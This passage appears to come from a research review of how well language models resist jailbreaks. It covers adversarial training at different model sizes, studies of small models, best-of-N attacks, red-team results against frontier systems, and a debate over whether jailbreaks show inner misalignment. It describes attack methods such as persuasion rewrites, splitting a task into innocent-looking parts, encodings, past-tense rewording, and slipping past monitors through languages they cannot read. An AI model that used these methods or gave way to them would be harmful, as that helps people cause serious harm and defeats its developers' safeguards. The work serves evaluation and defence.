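The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. If the slope a were 0.5, for example, a hundred times as much computation would multiply the odds by ten and raise a success rate of 1% to about 9%. A smaller slope is better for the defender. Larger models often had smaller slopes, with exceptions such as BEAST on spam.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

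Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against GCG. In each round they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples from the pool and clean data. They strengthened the attack from 8 search steps to 64 as training went on. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas robust image classifiers lose some accuracy on clean images.

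Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to become equally robust, but each round took more computation. Suppose a model ten times larger needs half as many rounds. It learns from half as many examples, but its training takes five times as much computation, so it is more sample-efficient and less compute-efficient. Large models that started out more robust kept their lead during training without extending it.

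Larger models also stayed more robust under some changes to the attack. After training against strings at the end of the input, large models kept most of their robustness when the researchers put the string nine-tenths of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted a string at the beginning. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. Protection transferred less well from weak attacks to strong ones. Training against random tokens cut GCG's success rate on small models from over 95% to under 75% and helped large models less, perhaps because they had already learned whatever simple lesson there is to learn from random tokens.

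### When both sides spend more

To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues worked out how much computation GCG needs for a 2% chance of success on one input. Call this A, and call the computation spent on adversarial training D. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the results for one model size lie close to a line with slope s, which means that

$$A \propto D^{\,s}.$$

The slope was below 1 at every size they tested. If it were 0.8, for instance, and a defender doubled D, the attacker would need to raise A by a factor of only 2^0.8, or about 1.7, to keep the same success rate. The slope was lower still when the attack differed from the one used in training.

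Howe and colleagues still think that defence could win in the long run, because the whole line moves in the defender's favour as models grow. The earlier example shows how this can happen even though large models are less compute-efficient. Training the model that is ten times larger takes five times as much compute, but an attack with the same number of search steps takes ten times as much, because each step runs the larger model. If larger models also take more steps to break, as the larger Pythia models did, the attacker needs even more compute. A defender who kept increasing both size and training could therefore gain the advantage, although at any fixed size an equal increase in compute on both sides favours the attacker.

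This argument leaves out the computation needed to pretrain the larger model, which is far greater than the computation used for adversarial training. On spam detection, for example, adversarial training with 0.001% of the pretraining computation cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%. Leaving out pretraining is reasonable if developers will build larger models anyway. The slope also ignores that a developer trains a model once, while an attacker who can't reuse a suffix has to compute a new one for every input. The weakest part of the argument is its extrapolation from tasks as simple as spotting spam to a model that has to judge any request in any wording.

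The experiments support Christiano's guess that greater capacity makes adversarial training work better. They hardly test Yudkowsky's prediction, which was about squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. GCG is far weaker than such an intelligence, yet its success rate still rose with every increase in computation, including against the adversarially trained models.

### Chat models small enough for a phone

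*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 open chat models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. The study put 70 harmful questions to each model, both directly and through 11 kinds of attack, and computed the rank correlation between model size and attack success. This correlation is +1 if success always rises with size and −1 if it always falls. The correlation between size and average success over all attacks was +0.11, too small to distinguish from chance.

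For two attacks, larger models were clearly more vulnerable. The correlation between model size and vulnerability was +0.44 for AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks by mutating them, and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive, which adds a suffix found by search to an elaborate handwritten prompt. In the SmolLM2 family, AutoDAN's success rate rose from 0% on the smallest model to 34.3% on the middle one and 61.4% on the largest.

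Wang and colleagues think that the smallest models often fail to follow a complicated prompt, so they give an irrelevant answer instead of a harmful one. Results from the two MobiLlama models support this, as they answered 53% and 64% of the harmful questions when asked directly, but only 1% and 9% when the attacker worked up to the question over several turns. The lower rates don't mean these models are safe, since they still answer most harmful questions asked directly. The model families that best resisted complex attacks also gave the least relevant replies. Wei and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2023, when GPT-3.5 couldn't read the coded requests that worked on GPT-4.

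A larger model can therefore be better at refusing direct requests but more vulnerable to an attack. StableLM's 12-billion-parameter chat model answered 19% of direct requests, compared with 76% for the 1.6-billion-parameter version, but SimpleAdaptive succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model and 80% of those to the smaller. Larger models aren't always more vulnerable, however. AutoDAN succeeded on only 10% of requests to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, compared with 49% for the 4-billion-parameter version.

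### Seven models and two judges

A weak or missing correlation can also come from too few models or a poor measure of attack success. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The rank correlation between model size and attack success was −0.64, so larger models tended to be safer, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). With seven models, only a correlation beyond about ±0.79 would have been significant, so the study can't rule out a fairly strong effect of size.

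The ranking of the seven models depended on the judge. A program that looked for stock refusal phrases ranked Llama 3.1 8B last, with an attack success rate of 40.8%. A language model that read the replies put the rate at 18.4%, the second lowest. Most of the difference arose because the program recognised only straight apostrophes, and 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals used curly ones.

The second judge, Phi-4, also has problems. It was one of the seven models in the test, and Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked its ratings against human labels. It rated only 2.6% of all replies as fully harmful, and most of the successes were replies it rated partly harmful. The study's figures for fully harmful replies alone give a correlation of about +0.3 with model size, so even the direction of the trend depends on how much harm counts as a success. However, that correlation is based on only about 45 replies.

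### What it costs to break a larger model

Success rates also don't measure how hard the attacker had to work. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the average number of arithmetic operations each attack had used per request by the time half the requests had produced a harmful reply. They allowed up to ten attempts per request and tested GCG and two other attacks. PAIR used a language model to rewrite the request after each failure, and the third attack picked at random from a few fixed templates, most of them in ordinary language, based on Wei and colleagues' methods.

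GCG took 19.8 times as much compute against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as against the 0.5-billion-parameter one on requests from *JailbreakBench*, and the template attack took 2.7 times as much. The ratios on *HarmBench* were almost the same, at 20 and 2.8. The table gives the *HarmBench* compute figures in trillions of operations.

| Measure | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, cost | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
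| PAIR, cost | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Templates, cost | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| GCG, success within ten attempts | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| PAIR, success within ten attempts | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Templates, success within ten attempts | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against GCG and hardly at all against templates. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each run takes about 14 times as much compute, and an attack would use more compute even if it needed no more attempts. Dividing the increase in attack compute by 14 gives a plausible result for GCG, 1.4 times as many attempts, but not for templates. There it implies that the larger model would fall after a fifth as many attempts, although the table shows that it held out slightly better.

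The division fails because of what the study counts. The cost of one template attempt is

$$c = 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J,$$

where N_M is the number of parameters in the model under attack, L_gen the length of its reply in tokens, N_J the number of parameters in the judge and L_J the length of the text that the judge reads. The judge has 8 billion parameters whichever model it is judging, and it reads far more tokens than the model writes. Its share of the cost doesn't grow with the model, and for templates it is most of the cost. GCG has a further term for its 128 trial swaps per step, which does grow with the model, so the judge matters less there.

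The formula can't give the exact number of attempts either. At the study's stated text lengths, one call to the judge would take about 32 trillion operations, more than the 8.2 trillion the study reports for the whole template attack on the smallest model.

The success rates after ten attempts allow a rough estimate that avoids the problem. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts would be (1 − p)^n. For GCG that share was 1% on the small model and 27% on the large one, so the larger model takes

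$$\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.27} \approx 3.5$$

times as many attempts to reach a given success rate. The same calculation for templates gives about 1.6. These are only approximate, because requests differ in difficulty and each GCG step builds on the last. But both numbers are above 1, as they should be, and together with the cost figures they imply that the cost per attempt rose about six times for GCG and less than twice for templates. Both are well below 14, as we'd expect with a judge of fixed size.

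The contrast between the attacks is smaller than the headline figures suggest. If the attacker read the replies personally instead of paying for a judge, each attempt would cost about 14 times as much on the larger model as on the smaller one with either attack, and the total cost would rise roughly 50-fold for GCG and 23-fold for templates. GCG's cost would still rise more, but by a factor of about two instead of seven. The template attack would remain extremely cheap on both models.

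The protection against GCG may not hold against a more determined attacker either. Ten steps of 128 trial swaps each take about 1,300 runs of the model, compared with 513,000 in the version Jain and colleagues tested. An attacker can also search on a small model and use the result on a large one. Suffixes that Ehghaghi and colleagues found on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on Qwen3 8B for 15% of *HarmBench* requests and 6% of *JailbreakBench* requests. Searching longer on the small model soon stopped helping, so this method saves money but works on few requests.

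### Ten thousand tries

An attacker with a program can make far more than ten attempts. In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker tries many random variations of a refused request and needs only one to work. Earlier studies reported that the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded after N tries falls as a power law, N^(−ν), with a fixed exponent ν. This would let a tester predict the effect of a long attack from a short one.

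Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found that the exponent isn't fixed. On Qwen2.5 3B it rose from about 0.1 after two tries to more than 2 after a few hundred. Suppose request b has an average chance p_b of producing an unsafe reply on each try. The share of requests still unbroken after N tries is then roughly

$$S(N) \approx \big\langle e^{-N p_b} \big\rangle_b,$$

where the brackets stand for the average over requests. Easy requests fall first and hard ones remain, so the shape of the curve depends on how difficulty varies. Biroli writes p_b as e^(−E_b), where E_b is a barrier that differs between requests and approximately follows a bell curve. With barriers estimated from 100 variations of each request, this model predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 tries to within about 25%. The best earlier method was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

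The spread of the barriers can matter as much as their average. Biroli estimated an average barrier of 3.07 with a standard deviation of 0.55 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model, and an average of 4.40 with a standard deviation of 1.76 for the 7-billion-parameter model. An average request therefore succeeds about once in 22 tries on the smaller model and once in 81 on the larger. A request two standard deviations harder than average succeeds about once in 65 tries on the smaller model and once in 2,750 on the larger. But the larger model is weaker against a request two standard deviations easier than average, which succeeds about once in 2.4 tries, compared with once in 7 on the smaller model. A larger model could thus do worse than a smaller one in a test with one try per request and much better in a test with a thousand.

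These figures don't isolate the effect of size. Biroli mostly varied the requests by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, which an ordinary user can't do. The amount of noise was set separately for each model so that their success rates would be comparable. The main judge also labelled far too many replies unsafe. In a blind check of replies from the 3-billion-parameter model, a human agreed with only 14% of its unsafe verdicts, compared with 79% of a second judge's. Using the second judge gave much higher barriers, but the prediction method still worked.

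In testing, the share of requests that remain unbroken eventually falls much faster than any power law. Biroli attributes this to the finite number of test requests. Once nearly all of them have been broken, the curve reflects only the hardest request in the set and can't show how well the model would resist harder ones.

### Models of the same size

Training can change a model's robustness more than a large change in size does. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The template attack succeeded on every *HarmBench* request against the base model within ten attempts. The success rate fell to 50% after the model had learned to imitate example replies, then rose to 67% after preference optimisation and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The rate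 differed by only five percentage points between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models in the same study.

The two later stages of Tulu 3's training made the model easier to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data included too few attacks and that the final stage rewarded correct answers without preserving careful refusals, but they didn't test either explanation. In most of the pairs of models that Wang and colleagues compared, the one trained with preference optimisation was also easier to attack. For one 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM model, the average attack success rate was 42% after imitation training alone and 61% in the version that also had preference optimisation. In Meade and colleagues' tests of GCG, however, the preference-optimised models were the robust ones. Evidently, one can't infer much about a model's robustness from the type of training it had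 without knowing which replies that training rewarded.

Even training meant for safety can help against one attack and hurt against another. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra reinforcement learning on hostile prompts in ordinary language. On *HarmBench*, PAIR's success rate was lower on this version than on the original (75% versus 98%), but GCG's was higher (67% versus 36%).

Differences in the amount of pretraining data can also look like an effect of size. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on more text tended to answer fewer direct harmful requests, with a rank correlation of −0.49. More data gave no clear protection against the SimpleAdaptive attack, where the correlation was +0.15.

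### Computation spent while answering

Developers can also use more computation on each reply without changing the model. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, so a reply takes 14 times as much computation if the model is 14 times larger, or if the same model writes and reads 14 times as many tokens of reasoning. These two changes may affect robustness differently. Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning often protected o1 models when the prompt contained a clear rule, but much less reliably against harmful requests. Howe and colleagues found no consistent gain from size alone.

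Adversarial training also requires extra computation only once, while longer reasoning requires it for every reply, including replies to harmless questions. An attacker running the model on their own hardware must also generate the longer reasoning at each attempt. This is a real obstacle to a search that needs thousands of attempts, but a minor one for someone with a prompt that usually works. In Wu and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning left Qwen3-8B's refusal rate almost unchanged, so each attempt took more computation but was about as likely to succeed.

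## Frontier models under attack in 2025 and 2026

Most of the models in the studies of model size were small and open. The strongest models run on their developers' servers, usually behind filters and monitors that outsiders can't inspect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested such systems since late 2023, often together with the companies that build them. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system whose safeguards the institute had tried to break. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

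### Effort and capability

At least some systems had become much harder to attack. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a public attack. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours and a new attack. The comparison covers only one pair of systems, and the 10-minute figure mostly reflects a known weakness that the developer had left open.

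In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about the institute's work, Davies described equally large differences at a single point in time. One model resisted for about 5 hours on biological requests and 10 minutes on other harmful ones. Recent models from different companies resisted for 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The institute tested whether more capable models were harder to break, using attacks from a public competition it had run with the company Gray Swan AI. It compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of general capability. The correlation was about 0.31, meaning that a linear relationship with GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). More capable models did slightly better, but GPQA scores were a weak predictor of how well a model would resist attack. Howe and colleagues had found much the same for model size in their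 controlled experiments.

The institute credits the improvement mainly to the effort that companies put into building and testing defences. It published capability scores but no measure of effort, so the evidence for this is indirect. The strongest evidence is the 30-fold difference within one model, which the model's general capability can't explain. Effort may not explain the whole difference either. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for help with a biological weapon, so a developer can block such requests strictly without annoying many users.

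A model's capability can also help the attacker. If the model understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring system can't read, the attacker can use that language or code to talk to the model unnoticed.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* repeated that the institute had broken every model it had tested, and introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute's later research posts, up to late November, are mostly about monitoring and misaligned behaviour. Its record of breaking every model may have ended in June, however. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that testers including the institute spent thousands of hours in total attacking that model's safeguards before release, and that none found a universal jailbreak for its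 cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually.

### The trained model and the system around it

Fable 5 resisted those testers with help from classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an earlier example. A classifier can stop an attack that would have worked on the model, but it doesn't change the model's own disposition. Of the five types of defence that Xu and colleagues identify, only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The others are input filters, instructions in the system prompt, intervention while the model writes, and output filters.

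Anthropic sells the same model under two names, with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable is for general use, and its safeguards pass queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos has fewer safeguards and is for approved organisations. A jailbreak that fails on Fable might therefore work on Mythos, although both have the same weights and so the same trained disposition.

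In June 2026, Anthropic had to repair the system quickly. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted access to both versions because Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this was routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic mentions no change to the model, so the improvement is not evidence that the model itself had become more likely to refuse such requests.

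A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, includes tests with and without the model's safeguards. In one test without classifiers, Anthropic sent plainly harmful requests in seven languages and measured how often the replies did not help with the harm. With no system prompt, the rate was 94.67% for Fable 5.1 and 96.94% for Fable 5. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat service, the rates were 99.53% and 99.54%. The newer model was somewhat worse on its own, but the difference almost disappeared when a page of written instructions was added. The requests were direct, so the figures measure ordinary refusal more than resistance to attack.

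With the full safeguards in place, outside testers had little success. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly known software vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, the testers split a task into parts that each looked defensive or educational and never told the model the overall aim. Four of those sessions led to a working attack, but only because a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can do little against this method, because no single request reveals the harm. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan put 200 harmful or borderline questions to Fable 5.1 and got useful information on two, both borderline.

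*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares different companies' deployed systems by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components and had a program recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that covered every domain cost $58, and finding one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

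The leaderboard ranks complete systems, so it can't show whether Grok's training was worse or its filters were weaker. It is consistent with the institute's view that investment matters, because FAR.AI says every weakness it found had a known defence that other companies already used.

### Three Claude models and 7,826 harmful requests

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on a much wider range of harms. The study began with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco added Fable 5.1 some months later. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech and fraud to malware and child abuse. An open model without safety restraints wrote the attacks. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judges, each a model from a different company, rated it harmful.

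Franco ran two kinds of attack in full against all three models. In tree search, the attacker model writes several versions of a request, looks at the replies, and develops the most promising versions for up to three rounds. In the persuasion attack, it rewrites the request once, before seeing any reply, using techniques such as an appeal to authority. Franco also tried PAIR, which Ehghaghi and colleagues had used on smaller models, and six fixed ways of disguising a request, including encodings, ciphers and stock role play. The table gives the attack success rates.

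| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search and persuasion, pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| PAIR (part of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | – |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |
| Tree search, non-empty replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, non-empty replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

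The pooled rates are averages over the two attacks, but an attacker could try both and need only one to work. Franco doesn't report the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded. Given the separate rates, that share must be between 8.5% and 11.5% for Opus 4.8, between 5.0% and 5.4% for Fable 5, and between 8.8% and 16.4% for Fable 5.1.

Fixed disguises had almost stopped working. Franco tried them 46,956 times on each of the two older models and got 80 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5. Even if each harmful reply was to a different request, the six disguises together would have worked on only 1.0% of the requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of those to Fable 5. In 2023, a single role-play prompt worked on 75% of Wei and colleagues' requests to GPT-4. Developers have had years to train and filter against these disguises, so the result is weak evidence of how the models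 would respond to an unpublished one.

The attacks that still worked gave the model a new and plausible reason to help, such as research or security training. Feedback from the model helped the attacker less than one might expect. More than half of the successful tree searches against the two Fable models succeeded in the first round, and a single persuasive rewrite worked nearly as well as the whole search against Fable 5.1.

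### Why the newest model did worse

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, had the highest pooled attack success rate. Nearly all of its difference from Opus 4.8 comes from persuasion attacks, since the gap of 0.23 percentage points on tree search is small enough to be chance. But Fable 5.1 was more robust than Fable 5 to tree search on child-safety requests, where the success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

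Fable 5 scored better partly because it often returned nothing, and an empty reply can't be harmful. It returned text on 56.1% of attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only non-empty replies, the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on tree search almost disappeared, but the differences on persuasion remained.

The empty replies, which Franco treats as the model declining to engage, may instead come from a classifier blocking the request, since a model that declines normally writes a refusal. Franco says that the study did not model production safeguards such as output filters, but it reached the models through a hosted service, where some safeguards may have been active. The results by subject fit this explanation. Requests to develop software exploits never succeeded against either Fable model, whose classifiers target such requests,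 but succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8. If blocked requests had gone to Opus 4.8 instead, as they do for ordinary users, some would probably have succeeded.

Fable 5.1 did worst on requests about psychological manipulation, where the two attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time, and white-collar crime, where they succeeded 31.7% of the time. Anthropic lists fraud and general financial crime as outside the scope of Fable's cybersecurity classifiers, so the model probably relied more on its own training on these subjects. The Fable models' strong results on exploits may therefore reflect a filter, while Fable 5.1's weak results on manipulation may reflect a trained disposition.

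Anthropic's own tests without classifiers also found Fable 5.1 somewhat worse than Fable 5, which suggests that the model itself had changed. But a change of attacker also weakens Franco's comparison. A newer model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, because the first attacker was no longer the strongest available. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised the success rates of both kinds of attack about equally, whereas the rate for persuasion rose far more. However, a better attacker might help persuasion more, because a persuasion attack depends entirely on one piece of writing, while a tree search can recover from a poor first attempt. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would show how much the change of attacker mattered, but Franco has not done so.

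Franco read a small sample of Fable 5.1's replies to persuasion attempts that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a defensive or educational remark, then gave the requested content anyway, for instance by listing manipulation tactics as things to recognise. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its tests without classifiers. In one case, the model declined to name a drug dose but gave details on making the injection safer. Many of these replies discouraged drug use, and Anthropic says its grading was deliberately strict.

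In the models Qi and colleagues studied, a reply that opened with a refusal usually kept refusing. In these newer replies, harmful content could follow an opening refusal, so anyone who judges a reply by its first few words will miss some of the harm.

### Weak attacks

As with Vicuna in 2023, low success rates can mean a robust model or a poor attack. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, put the problem in terms of bounds. For an input x and a model f, the quantity of interest is the largest change in output that any allowed change to the input can cause:

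$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big).$$

Here C(x) is the set of allowed inputs and d measures how far apart two outputs are. An attack finds one bad input, so it shows that δ* is at least a certain size. Showing that δ* is no larger requires a mathematical proof, called a certificate. Researchers have certificates for some small image classifiers, but the methods don't scale well, and applying them to large language models is even harder. In practice, tests of large language models provide only the lower bound.

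Image researchers can check the quality of an attack by removing the limit on how much it may change a picture. The attacker can then replace the picture with a different one, so if the attack still fails, the test must be faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't carry over to chat models. Automated attacks on these models often fail even with no limit on the prompt and no special defences, and human attackers still do better, as Rando and colleagues also found. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that tests using such attacks overestimate robustness.

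FAR.AI's headline costs are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is an estimate for one set of tools, some of which FAR.AI deliberately held back, and a skilled person might spend much less.

### Changing judges

Schwinn and colleagues also warn that a judge run by a company may change without notice, which makes results from different dates hard to compare. Franco dealt with this by giving all the replies to the same five judges, after one judge in an earlier panel of three had confirmed nearly everything. The new panel still disagreed widely, with individual judges rating between 20.0% and 66.5% of the same 6,840 suspect replies as harmful.

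The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on how many of the five judges must count an attack as successful. If one vote is enough, the pooled success rate is slightly higher for Opus 4.8, the older model (10.39%), than for Fable 5.1 (9.91%). If all five judges must agree, the rate for Fable 5.1 (4.11%) is three times the rate for Opus 4.8 (1.37%). Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every voting rule.

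The judges also saw only the replies that another model had flagged during the attack. In the tree search against Fable 5.1, the attacker model did the flagging, and the panel confirmed 93.8% of the replies it flagged, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5. This high share suggests that the attacker flagged only obvious cases and may have missed others, in which case the 8.75% in the table is too low.

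An attack success rate totaled over many kinds of harm can also reflect the developer's policy as well as the model's robustness. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of tests that count copyright violations as security failures, even for models whose developers never trained them to avoid copying. Franco's categories include intellectual property, medical advice and financial advice. A developer who decides that a model should answer more questions on these subjects will raise the model's attack success rate without making the model easier to manipulate. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend testing each kind of harm separately.

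### Defences tested against known attacks

Most defences proposed for image classifiers later failed, often against attacks that were already standard when the defences appeared. Schwinn and colleagues blame reliance on secrecy, which can make a defence look strong only because the attacker doesn't know how it works. They prefer tests on open models, where the attacker knows everything about the defence and other researchers can repeat the result.

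Few of the results for frontier systems meet that standard. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for its new classifier covers the technique that Amazon had reported, not what an attacker would find after studying the new classifier. FAR.AI built its attacks from known components and describes its leaderboard as a minimum standard. The institute's automated attack of February 2026 shows the limits of testing with known attacks, because it was new and worked on systems that had held up well until then.

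Anthropic's internal test of Fable 5.1 comes closer. Its automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the system, learns when a classifier has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5, but the attacker's tasks are all in cybersecurity, so the test would not have detected a change in how the model responds to persuasion on other subjects.

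The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced another version in November, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. Results changed in both directions between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the earlier success rates may not apply to this version.

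## What a successful attack says about a model's values

People who accept all the reported attack success rates can still disagree about what the attacks show. One might think that a jailbroken model never acquired the value its developers wanted, another might think that it has the value but an attacker fooled it, and a third might see only the misuse of a tool. The difference matters in practice because an input filter can stop much misuse but would not help against a system that pursues bad goals unprompted.

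### The case for a misgeneralised goal

A February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, takes jailbreaks as evidence of inner misalignment. A model is inner misaligned if it behaves well in training but has learned a different objective from the intended one, and so behaves badly when conditions change. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

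The writer considers only plainly harmful requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. A model trained on most of the internet can recognize that helping would be wrong, and apparently still can while jailbroken. The training signal was correct, because no human rater marked such instructions as a good reply. AI companies also have strong commercial and legal reasons to stop jailbreaks. Yet simple tricks, such as translating the request or putting it in the past tense, have kept working. The writer concludes that models probably understand the rule against helping people cause serious harm, but have learned narrow substitutes for it that produce refusals only on prompts like those in training.

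The post argues against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will come to share simple human values without much special effort because their training text is full of them. The writer attributes this kind of optimism to Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Jan Leike. If the view were right, the rule against causing serious harm should be among the easiest values to instil. It is simple and common in ordinary text, and developers have trained models on it for years.

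Some of the premises are weaker than they look. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's internal signal of harm can stay high during a jailbreak, but the post's list of tricks includes translation into Zulu, and Ifebi and colleagues' results suggest that a model may not recognise a harmful request in Zulu at all. The training signal was also less clear than the post suggests. Raters never rewarded nerve-agent instructions, but they rewarded models for following instructions and playing roles, which is the source of Wei and colleagues' competing objectives. Franco's tests also showed that the simple tricks have largely stopped working on the best-defended systems, though filters may be part of the reason.

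Calling this a "goal" also goes beyond the evidence. A jailbroken model competently does what the prompt asks, but it usually shows no sign of wanting anything more. The attacks show that the learned rule is narrower than the intended one, but they don't show that the model pursues some other objective. This still counts against alignment by default, which predicts that a simple, heavily trained rule would generalise. The writer adds that if companies stopped jailbreaks after many years of trial and error, this wouldn't show that alignment had been easy.

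### Breaking points, deception and misuse

Optimists' general answer to arguments from jailbreaks is that good values don't require perfect robustness. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make almost anyone act badly, but nobody concludes that all people have bad values. On this view, the important question is whether an agent seeks or avoids situations that would corrupt it. Someone who knows that drinking makes them violent, and cares about this, avoids drinking. An AI system that knew some inputs could override its values might take similar precautions, and such a system should be easier to build than one that no input can corrupt.

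This is a sensible criterion, but jailbreak tests don't measure it, because the attacker supplies the input and the model can't leave. Chatbots may say they don't want to be jailbroken, but that is weak evidence when they have nothing to gain from a jailbreak. The comparison with torture is also reasonable for an attack that took an expert seven hours to find, but it is a poor excuse for a model that gives dangerous instructions because the request is in the past tense.

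An attack can succeed by deceiving a model about the facts without overriding its values. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, one reader cited *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys an alien planet because he believes the battle is a simulation. His values may be fine, since he was wrong only about the facts. Another commenter applied this to a well-known jailbreak in which the user claims that their late grandmother used to sing them a recipe for napalm as a lullaby. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, and repeating it would do no further harm. The commenter thinks the model makes a defensible moral judgement about a story it should not have believed, and argues that such stories could only work on a model that has learned some moral system for them to appeal to.

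That inference depends on whether the model believes the story. Millière noted that models can usually recognise far-fetched stories as odd when asked directly. If a model would call the story false and still act on it, nobody has deceived it in the ordinary sense, and the story may work because compliant replies tend to follow that kind of text. A tester could check by asking the model, in the same conversation, how likely the story is to be true. The defence also doesn't cover attacks that give the model no reason to comply. A GCG suffix contains no story, and Golchin and Wetter got most harmful requests answered by replacing alarming words with neutral ones.

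Some people call jailbreaks misuse because the model does what its user wants. Nobody calls a kitchen knife misaligned because someone used it to hurt a person, and expecting a product to refuse its own user on its maker's behalf sets an unusually high standard. The dispute is partly about words, since a jailbroken model can be aligned with its user and misaligned with its developer. But the misuse reading fails when the attacker is not the user, as when an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and then acts against the person it works for. What an attack shows about a model's values also depends on how much provocation it took. We'd call someone violent if a mild insult made them hit people, but probably not if they did it only after being drugged.

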